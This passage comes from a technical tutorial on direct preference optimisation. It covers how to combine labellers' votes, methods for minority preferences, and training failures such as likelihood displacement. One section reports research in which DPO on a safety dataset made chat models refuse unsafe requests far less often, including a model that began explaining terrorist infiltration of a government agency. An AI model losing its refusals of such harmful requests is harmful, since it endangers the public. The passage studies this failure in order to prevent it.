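Taking the majority of more votes makes the minority's view even less likely to win. With nine labellers on each pair, it would win only 0.6% of the time. This is an advantage for factual questions. If 15% of votes are mistakes, a majority of three cuts the error rate to 6%, and a majority of nine almost eliminates errors. Majority voting is therefore a good way to label whether a response misdescribes a driving assessment, but a poor way to record views on whether the father should keep his keys.

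Keeping only unanimous pairs removes many careless labels, but it also removes the contested questions. The model then gets no direct training on those questions, so its answers to them depend on what it learned before DPO or from other pairs.

Averaging needs ratings rather than votes. Suppose three people rate the assessment response 4, 4 and 1 out of 5, and the response that advises taking the keys 3, 3 and 5. The assessment wins a majority vote by two to one, but the other response has the higher average, 3.7 against 3. Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel, but only if they use the scale in the same way, and the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did not. Like a majority vote, it still produces a single winner.

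### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share $p$ of labellers who preferred the first response. If $m$ is that response's margin over the second, the loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{soft}}(m)=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=p$, or

$$m^*=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a vote of three to one, $p=0.75$ and the best margin is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. The table compares the soft label with a hard label that records only the winner:

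| Margin | Loss with a hard label | Loss with a soft label of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.10 | 0.288 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.799 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.257 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. The soft label includes the dissenting vote, so its loss rises once the margin exceeds 1.10.

Keeping every vote as a separate training example gives the same optimum, because the losses for four votes on a pair add up to four times the soft-label loss. Pairs with more votes count for more unless the developer reweights them. Separate examples can also record who cast each vote, which a vote share cannot. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that training on vote shares matches the likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. They find it surprising that several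 prominent projects still reduced the votes on each pair to a single winner.

Shares estimated from a few votes are imprecise. If 75% of a population prefers a response, four randomly chosen labellers will be unanimous for it 32% of the time, split three to one for it 42% of the time, tie 21% of the time and favour the other response 5% of the time. A unanimous vote also gives a share of 100%, which again pushes the margin to grow without limit. One simple remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side, so that four to nil becomes five to one and the best margin is $\ln 5$, or 1.61. Since similar pairs affect the same network weights, some of the remaining noise averages out over the dataset.

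Even with soft labels, the best policy at small $\beta$ gives the majority's response almost every time, instead of dividing its answers in proportion to the votes.

A model trained on every vote may still fail to identify contested questions. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored two responses about as far apart when labellers had disagreed as when they had agreed. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels scored the responses 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs and 1.34 points apart on pairs with strong preferences in both directions. Models trained on the individual votes had the same weakness, although their scores were closer together overall. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each response distinguished the two kinds of pair better. The experiments did not include DPO, but its implicit reward has the same form as a standard reward model.

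### Corrections for mistaken labels

Some versions of DPO assume that a known proportion of labels is wrong. Their code can look like the code for soft labels, but they treat disagreement quite differently.

Label smoothing limits overconfidence by replacing every hard label with the same soft one. If the developer expects 10% of labels to be wrong, each recorded winner gets a weight of 0.9 and each loser 0.1. The best margin is then about 2.2 for every pair, whether the labellers were unanimous or split three to one.

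Robust DPO, proposed by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues in 2024, tries to undo the errors. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, describe losses of this type as typically assuming one error rate for the whole dataset. If each label has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, and $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary loss, the correction can take the form

$$\tilde{\ell}(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

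Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. If the correction is applied to every vote in a three-to-one split, an error rate of 10% implies a true share of $(0.75-0.1)/0.8$, or 81%, and raises the best margin from 1.10 to 1.47. With an error rate of 25%, the implied share is 100%, and the margin can grow without limit. The correction then treats the fourth labeller's vote as a mistake. That is right if the labeller misread the response, but it discards a sincere view if the labeller put road safety first.

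PLC-DPO does not need a fixed error rate. It decides during training how to treat each pair, based on the model's own margin:

1. It measures how far the pair's margin lies above or below the recent average, in standard deviations.
2. It turns this into three weights that add up to one. A high margin favours "clean", a low margin favours "flipped", and a margin near the average favours "tie".
3. It mixes three losses in these proportions: the ordinary DPO loss, the same loss with the two responses swapped, and a loss that is lowest when the margin is zero.
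4. It blends the result with ordinary DPO. Early in training it applies no correction, and later it corrects a pair more strongly when one of the three weights dominates.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, mostly with a reward model as judge. PLC-DPO's average win rate was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. When they deliberately reversed 30% of the training labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PLC-DPO still won 62% of comparisons on the Vicuna questions against a DPO model trained on the original labels. However, the PLC-DPO model's win rate was higher with 20% of labels reversed (71%) than with 5% (67%), so differences of a few points on this small benchmark may be noise.

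PLC-DPO identifies wrong labels only roughly. With 20% of labels reversed, a randomly chosen reversed pair had a larger "flipped" weight than a randomly chosen untouched pair 73% of the time. With only 5% reversed, "flipped" received more than a quarter of the total weight, which Cho and colleagues attribute partly to errors and ambiguous pairs already in the data. On MultiPref, the average "tie" weight was 0.081 for pairs whose labellers were unanimous and 0.090 for pairs whose labellers were divided, so it barely reflected human disagreement.

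This is especially dangerous for minority views. Once a model has learned from most labellers to recommend an assessment, a vote for taking the keys will tend to have a low margin. PLC-DPO may then classify the vote as flipped and train on its opposite. Majority voting ignores a dissenting vote, but this correction can count it for the other side. Such methods are safest for correcting accidental reversals and factual errors. On questions of value, a developer should at least check whose votes the method would reverse.

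### Five ways to combine the same ratings

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on aggregation. They had an uncensored seven-billion-parameter model answer prompts from collections used to test models for bias and harmful behaviour. For some answers, they instructed the model to respond as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

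In the study, about three raters judged each of 1,761 answers. They disagreed on 85% of the answers, but this includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree".

The researchers turned the ratings into preference pairs, with the better-rated answer as the chosen response, and used DPO to train seven open models with between one and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from each model's score before training:

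| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that keeping all ratings works 53% better than majority voting. However, the methods did not have equal amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave the model 5,475 toxicity ratings, while averaging, majority voting and using a single rater all left one label per answer, or at most 1,761 labels. Only about 15% of answers, roughly 260, had full consensus. The paper does not report how many preference pairs each method produced, so the poor result for consensus may reflect a lack of data.

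The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer, since both give one label per answer, and averaging did clearly better. But majority voting is weak with three raters on a five-point scale. If they answer "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which may explain why majority voting did little better than a single rating. When three people choose between two responses and nobody calls a tie, there is always a majority, so the 53% advantage may not apply to ordinary preference pairs.

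Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating, even though an average does not record who disagreed. The experiment therefore supports using all the ratings, but it does not show that the model has to be trained on the disagreement itself.

A model that gave everyone the same bland answer could have a toxicity score of zero, so lower toxicity does not measure plurality. To measure plurality, the researchers would have had to test whether the answers described different views fairly or satisfied the people who held them.

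Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and the two-point version left out all neutral ones, so it had fewer ratings as well as less detail.

### What models learned from different groups

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences are statistically significant, but much smaller than the overall effect of training on toxicity ratings.

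These results show that the choice of labellers can change a model, but not that one group's model is better. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by its own standard, which the researchers checked against two human experts on only 50 answers. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness than liberals and White participants had, so the groups may have been looking for different things. The researchers did not ask participants to judge the models trained on their ratings.

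To compare DPO with GRPO, the researchers combined the toxicity and emotional-awareness data and used datasets of the same size for both methods. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. The changes with GRPO were 0.020 and 0.029. DPO trained on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243 and still raised emotional awareness by 0.068, so combining the data weakened the effect on toxicity without clearly strengthening the effect on emotional awareness.

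DPO's advantage over GRPO in the study by Ali and colleagues is hard to interpret, and it is weak evidence against GRPO in general. GRPO learns from newly sampled answers, which no participant had rated, and the paper does not explain how these answers were scored. If every new answer to a prompt had inherited the same human rating, every score would have equalled the group average, and GRPO would have had almost nothing to learn from. Lanchantin and colleagues scored each new answer separately and found GRPO and online DPO about equally good.

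### Why one model still blends the groups

Even a dataset that keeps every vote cannot make one DPO model serve two groups separately if their prompts look the same. Suppose that 80% of people mildly prefer the driving assessment, with a reward gap of one point, and 20% strongly prefer taking the keys, with a gap of six points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of votes for the assessment is

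$$0.8\,\sigma(1)+0.2\,\sigma(-6)\approx 0.585$$

With unlimited labels, DPO converges to a margin of $\log(0.585/0.415)$, about 0.34. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of recommending the assessment by about 31. If the reference model gave both responses equal probability, the trained model would recommend the assessment 97% of the time, to members of both groups.

The assessment has the lower average reward, however, because it gains $0.8\times1$ from the majority and loses $0.2\times6$ from the minority, a net loss of 0.4 points. The votes don't reflect this because each person has only one vote, however strongly they feel. In social choice theory, distortion is the loss of welfare when a decision rule uses only people's rankings of the options. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the concept to language models.

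It is debatable whether the average reward is the right goal. In the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point gap in reward means that a person would choose the lower-scoring response 27% of the time, and a six-point gap means that they would almost never choose it. The gap measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, which may not be the same as how much the outcome matters to them. A developer who wants to account for strength of feeling has to ask about it and then decide how to compare different people's answers.

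### Finding hidden groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that a developer cannot discover the groups from the labels and train a model for each if each person compares only one pair of responses, even with an unlimited number of people. They consider a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every comparison then splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had any preference.

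Three responses can reveal the difference. Suppose labellers choose the best of three pieces of advice: take the keys now, book an assessment, or leave the decision to the father. People who put safety first give these rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and people who put independence first give them −2, 0 and 2. The shares who choose each one are:

| Population | Take the keys | Book an assessment | Leave it to him |
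|---|---|---|---|
| Half safety first, half independence first | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In both populations, labellers comparing any two of the three responses would split evenly. But when they see all three at once, the assessment is much less popular in the divided population, because it is nobody's favourite there.

An earlier theorem from economics, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models, covers the general case. If each person chooses once from at least three options, the choices of unlimited people are enough to recover the distribution of preferences. The theorem requires that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that people's preferences do not affect which responses they see. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the distribution can be recovered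 for other forms of reward.

Many varied comparisons from the same person can also reveal that person's preferences. The number needed grows with the number of features in the reward, and the proof uses the probability of each choice, while a single label is only weak evidence of that probability. One advantage of a small panel is therefore that seven experts who each label 300 pairs reveal far more about their individual preferences than 2,100 crowd workers who label one pair each.

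EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues propose, assumes a chosen number of hidden labeller types and trains a policy for each. It alternates between two steps. First it estimates the probability that each labeller belongs to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the labeller's choices. Then it trains each policy with DPO on all the comparisons, weighted by these probabilities.

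Suppose policy A gives a labeller's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while policy B gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.336 and 0.1. If the two types of labeller are equally common, the probability that this labeller is type A is $0.336/0.436$, or 77%. The labeller's comparisons then get a weight of 0.77 in training policy A and 0.23 in training policy B.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated labellers with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each labeller gave one answer, and the table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked held-out responses correctly:

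| Method | Personality 1 (%) | Its opposite (%) | Personality 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate DPO with known personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Offering three options helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to training with known personalities remained. In a second test, based on opinion polls from four countries, each simulated labeller made 32 comparisons. EM-DPO ranked slightly more responses correctly than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan, and slightly fewer for Indonesia and Mexico. Neither test involved real people labelling a language model's answers.

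### One policy with the smallest worst regret

Often the developer can release only one model or doesn't know which type a user belongs to. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the separate policies with a min-max regret rule. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

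The rule is to find the shared policy that minimises the largest regret over all groups, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the reference model.

Suppose the shared policy in the earlier example recommends the assessment with probability $q$. If we ignore the KL penalty and assume that each group's own policy always gives the group its favourite advice, the majority's regret is $1-q$ and the minority's is $6q$. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $q=1/7$. The shared policy would therefore advise taking the keys 86% of the time, although 80% of people prefer the assessment.

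This rule protects the minority from a very bad outcome, but it ignores group size. A group of 2% with the same strong preference would have the same influence, and a group could gain more by exaggerating its preferences. The rule is easier to defend when one outcome would seriously harm a group than when people merely feel strongly.

The full calculation takes a lot of computation, so Chidambaram and colleagues approximated it by repeatedly training with DPO and giving more weight to groups with high regret. This lowered the largest regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the opinion polls, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personalities.

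### Calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues do not try to recover the real groups. They train a small set of reward models whose preferences match the votes. If three-quarters of labellers prefer the assessment, reward models with three-quarters of the total weight should prefer it too. They call the set $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared error over all pairs is at most $\varepsilon$:

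$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat p$ is the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first response and $p^*$ is the share of people who do.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed is at most of order $1/\varepsilon$. The reason is that if each model copied the preferences of one randomly chosen person, the expected squared error with $k$ models would be $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 models, this would be at most 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points or less. With seven, the typical error could be as high as 19 points. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false.

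In practice, reward models are added one at a time, each trained on the errors that the previous ones left. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four reward models were often enough to match held-out votes better than any single model that always sides completely with one response. That is a weak baseline, because such a model is off by 25 percentage points on a three-to-one vote, whereas one ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict a 75% chance and be exactly right.

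The better reason to use several reward models is that each can train a policy that consistently reflects one point of view. A developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. Random selection could make 75% of answers recommend an assessment even if each policy never varied its advice, which would avoid DPO's tendency to favour the majority at small $\beta$. However, Halpern and colleagues did not train the policies. They only used the reward models to rank sampled answers, and found that the rankings differed. Running several policies would also cost more than running one.

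Reward models that are calibrated on pairs may not represent real viewpoints. If the votes split evenly on every pair of the three pieces of advice, a reward model that puts safety first and another that puts independence first together match the votes perfectly. But so do a model that ranks the assessment first, taking the keys second and leaving the decision to the father last, and a model with the reverse ranking. Policies trained from this second pair could express views that none of the labellers hold.

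Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. This guards against extreme behaviour, but a model that represents a small minority will also disagree often with the rest of the population. Before removing a model, a developer should read the answers it ranks higher and the reasons labellers gave for similar choices.

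## Running the training and recognising instability

A DPO run is short and mechanically simple. For each batch of pairs, a program computes the loss and adjusts the policy's weights, often for only a few thousand updates in total. The loss almost always falls, but this does not guarantee a better model, because the loss can fall even while the policy becomes less likely to give the answers that labellers chose.

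### Settings for a run

A run usually starts from an SFT checkpoint, which also serves as the reference model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, followed the common practice of first fine-tuning on the chosen responses in the preference data. The table compares their settings with those that Sencar and colleagues used for the models trained with the NADA pairs:

| | NADA | *Rethinking DPO* |
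|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
| Pairs | 195,123 | About 64,000 (UltraFeedback) |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 3 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$, falling to $10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ or $10^{-6}$ |
| Beta | Not listed with the other settings | 0.1 |
| Hardware | 16 H100 GPUs | 4 RTX 3090 GPUs |

Both are close to Rafailov and colleagues' defaults. Sencar and colleagues used the same batch size, 64. Each of their 16 GPUs processed one pair at a time and added up the gradients from four pairs before each update.

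At that batch size, one pass over 195,123 pairs takes about 3,050 updates. The 5,386 expert pairs made up less than 3% of the data, or fewer than two per batch. Training on a panel's 2,000 pairs alone would give only 31 updates per pass. A developer with so few pairs can mix them into a larger dataset, where they have less influence, or train on them for several passes, which increases the risk of overfitting.

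The learning rate for DPO is usually much lower than for SFT. Sencar and colleagues started SFT at $1.5\times10^{-5}$, 15 times their rate for DPO. A lower rate makes sense because DPO lowers probabilities as well as raising them, and lowering them too sharply can make a model incoherent.

Beta does less to restrain training than its role in the theory suggests. It determines how soon a pair's gradient weight, $\sigma(-m)$, falls as the margin $m$ grows. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one must grow by a factor of nearly 500 million before the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. In a short run, the learning rate and the number of updates may therefore limit the policy's movement more than beta does.

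### What to log

The loss should start at 0.693 because every margin starts at zero. A different value suggests that the developer has loaded the wrong reference model or computed log-probabilities differently for the two models.

After that, a developer should record:

- the average change in log-probability since the reference model, separately for chosen and rejected responses
- the average margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin, on both training and held-out pairs
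- the length of new answers to a fixed set of prompts, and their KL divergence from the reference model
- the text of those answers.

Training software often multiplies the changes in log-probability by beta and reports them as the chosen and rejected "rewards". A negative chosen reward means the policy is less likely to write the chosen response than the reference model is. This can't be seen from the margin alone, because the margin is the difference between the two rewards.

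### What is stable about DPO

DPO is stable in the same way as supervised learning. The responses, labels and reference model stay fixed throughout training. There is no value model to update as the policy changes, and a bad batch of sampled answers cannot spoil the next update. For any one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to either response's log-probability has magnitude $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which never exceeds $\beta$.

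This stability applies to optimising the loss, not to the model's behaviour. As explained earlier, the loss does not fix the probability of either response, does not cover answers outside the dataset and, with a single label per pair, keeps falling as the margin grows.

### Likelihood displacement in the worked pair

The worked pair from the derivation, with $\beta=0.1$, ended with a loss of 0.403. The table sets that outcome beside a very different one with the same loss:

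| | Before training | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −60 | −58 | −61 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −50 | −55 | −58 |
| Chosen reward | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Rejected reward | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |

In the second outcome, the chosen response has only 37% of its original probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls over training, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

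Probabilities sum to one, so other answers gain whatever these two responses lose. The exact texts had almost no probability to lose, because a log-probability of −50 is a probability of about 2 in $10^{22}$. The danger is that similar answers, which depend on the same weights, tend to move with them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) showed this with a single training step on one pair. The chosen response and others with a similar meaning became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. The paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement.

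Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. Suppose the chosen response recommends a driving assessment for the elderly father. The displacement is benign if probability moves from that response to other ways of recommending an assessment. If it moves to advice to let him drive as he likes, they call the displacement catastrophic, because the model now gives advice that was never preferred in the training data.

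### Why similar responses cause it

Earlier explanations had blamed long responses, large datasets or small models. Razin and colleagues produced displacement without any of these. They trained models on one prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and used single tokens as the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

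| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" |

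When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants in spelling or spacing, but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite.

This follows from how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, the unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of the two lists, and a higher score means a higher probability. To raise the chosen token's score relative to the rejected token's, DPO shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

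An invented example with two numbers per token shows how this can go wrong. The first number measures how negative the token is and the second how emphatic. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1), which points away from negativity. Moving the hidden embedding half a step in that direction has these effects:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
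|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 80% | 42% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | +1 | 15% | 58% |

The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 16 to about 43, which lowers the DPO loss, but the model now usually outputs "Yes". In real training the unembeddings also change, which tends to raise the chosen token's probability, so displacement occurs only when effects like the one in the example outweigh this.

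For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $s_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen response and $s_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_w\|^2$$

A high CHES score predicts displacement. The derivation treats each hidden embedding as if training could adjust it freely, so Razin and colleagues tested the score on real models. They ranked the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking and trained a model on each group. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the groups with the lowest scores.

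The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. Huang and Goyal's advice to prefer pairs with few irrelevant differences may be compatible with avoiding high CHES scores, since two responses can share most of their wording and still have quite different embeddings. But the risk of displacement deserves attention when an expert panel compares two careful, accurate answers that differ in a single value judgement, because the model's embeddings of them may be very similar.

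### A safety dataset that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can cause training on a dataset to have the opposite of its intended effect. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model ranked refusals above compliant responses, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

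After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts one case in which Gemma refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after training.

Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also reduced refusals, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause. The best remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which made the models refuse more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares. A set of human-labelled responses from many models caused no displacement even without filtering.

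This remedy discards at least 85% of the data, which a small panel could hardly spare. A less wasteful rule here would be to avoid pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. For contested advice, the equivalent is to use only pairs whose responses recommend different things. That rule would exclude some useful comparisons, such as those between two accounts of the same disagreement, so a developer may prefer to keep them and monitor the log-probability of the chosen responses.

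### What later work added

Other researchers have often seen displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on DPO's tendency to drive down the probabilities of both responses. *ACPO* (2026), a paper on training models that take images as well as text, shows how this appears in training logs. With standard DPO, the rejected reward fell throughout. The chosen reward rose briefly and then declined markedly after step 1,000, a decline that would not have appeared if the run had been stopped early.

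Displacement can occur without making answers worse. Razin and colleagues noted that DPO often improves general chat, so much of the displacement there is probably benign. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, offer a further explanation based on the change in each token's log-probability in responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most tokens' log-probabilities moved by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10, making the token about 22,000 times less likely.

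A few such tokens can dominate the total. In a 200-token response, suppose that one token's log-probability falls by 10 and the log-probability of each of the other 199 rises by 0.03. The response's total falls by about 4, although all but one of its tokens have become more likely. This would explain how a model can write better answers while its log shows displacement. The position of the affected token still matters, because a change to the first word of a refusal can alter everything that follows.

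In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the judge's scores for the two responses, then trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the gap, the more slowly DPO learned and the lower the model's win rate. They suggest displacement as a reason, but responses with close scores don't necessarily have similar embeddings, since two very different answers can each deserve 7 out of 10.

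MixDPO, a method from Pang and colleagues, keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them differently. It first applies DPO to pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5, then SFT to the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. It outperformed ordinary DPO on three chat benchmarks. On questions of value, however, a small score gap may mean that both responses are defensible, and SFT on only one would teach the model to ignore the other.

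### Rejected responses that dominate training

*Rethinking DPO* traces the problem to the logarithm, which changes faster at small values than at large ones. In one of its examples, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 40% and the rejected response 10%. The loss is then four times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen one's. If the rejected response's probability falls to 1% and the chosen one's stays at 40%, the loss becomes 40 times as sensitive.

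Cho and colleagues conclude that the gradient can grow without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability itself, but training changes a model's scores, and a score has a limited effect on a token's log-probability. A small increase in a token's score raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is the token's probability. The factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90% and 0.99 for one with 1%, so the gradient on an unlikely rejected token's score can be about ten times that on a likely chosen token's score.

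In the logs, instability appears as a rejected reward that falls sharply while the chosen reward barely moves. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the rejected reward fell to −14.2 while the chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05. The loss in that run included an SFT term, which probably kept the chosen reward from falling too. The paper links this pattern to Ren and Sutherland's "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on whichever token was already the most likely at each position. The outputs may then become less varied.

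### Overfitting and training for too long

When DPO overfits to hard labels, almost every training pair soon has a positive margin and the margins keep growing. The loss on held-out pairs stops falling and then rises, because the policy is very confident about the pairs it ranks wrongly. A pair with a margin of −5 adds 5.0 to the loss, as much as about 740 pairs with a margin of +5. The share of held-out pairs ranked correctly may hardly change, so overfitting shows up earlier in the loss.

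In an extreme case, Cho and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, which a small panel could label. They made 100 passes over the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, 50 times the higher rate in their main experiments. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell throughout training. When asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, the DPO model began sensibly and then repeated one line of algebra over and over.

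Ordinary runs end long before this, but answer quality can still peak and then decline while the loss improves, as the overoptimisation curves for DPO showed. The simplest protection is to save several checkpoints during the run and choose between them by reading or judging new answers to held-out prompts. This takes some storage and labelling time but needs no change to the loss.

### Answers that grow longer

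DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so long responses can change the margin more than short ones. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05, the total rises by 5 for a 100-token response and by 20 for a 400-token response. When the chosen responses are usually longer, the policy can lower the loss by favouring length.

Average answer length on the fixed test prompts shows directly whether answers are getting longer, and it is more informative alongside the median and the longest answers. Adding expert preference pairs to the NADA training hardly changed the average, but the median rose from 260 words to 289 and the longest answer shrank from 2,188 words to 913. So DPO does not always make every answer longer.

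Efforts to prevent displacement can make the length problem worse. Razin and colleagues found that the chosen response was often longer in pairs with low CHES scores, while the rejected response was often longer in pairs with high scores. Removing pairs with high raw scores would leave a dataset in which the chosen response is usually the longer one, so they adjusted the score for length before filtering.

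### Changes to the loss

Several losses address these failures. In the formulas below, $r_w$ is the chosen response's reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $m$ is the margin.

**Identity preference optimisation (IPO)** replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=(m-1)^2$$

IPO's fixed target, a margin of 1, limits overfitting to hard labels. However, every pair gets the same target, equivalent to a 73% preference under the Bradley-Terry model, whether the comparison was clear or contested. When several people have voted on a pair, a soft label gives a better target. IPO doesn't prevent displacement because, like DPO, it depends only on the margin. Razin and colleagues saw similar results with IPO in their single-token tests.

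**An added supervised term** trains on the chosen response directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+SFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The supervised term counteracts displacement by pushing the chosen response up throughout training. In the refusal experiment it prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the data raised them more. Its weight, $\alpha$, is hard to choose. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the supervised pull on the chosen response is 20 times DPO's at the start, and about 84 times once the margin reaches 2, so training is then largely SFT. A value of $\alpha$ from a paper can't be interpreted without the exact formula, because some implementations divide the supervised term by the number of tokens, as MixDPO does for its SFT stage. For a 200-token response, the same $\alpha$ would then give a pull only a tenth of DPO's at the start.

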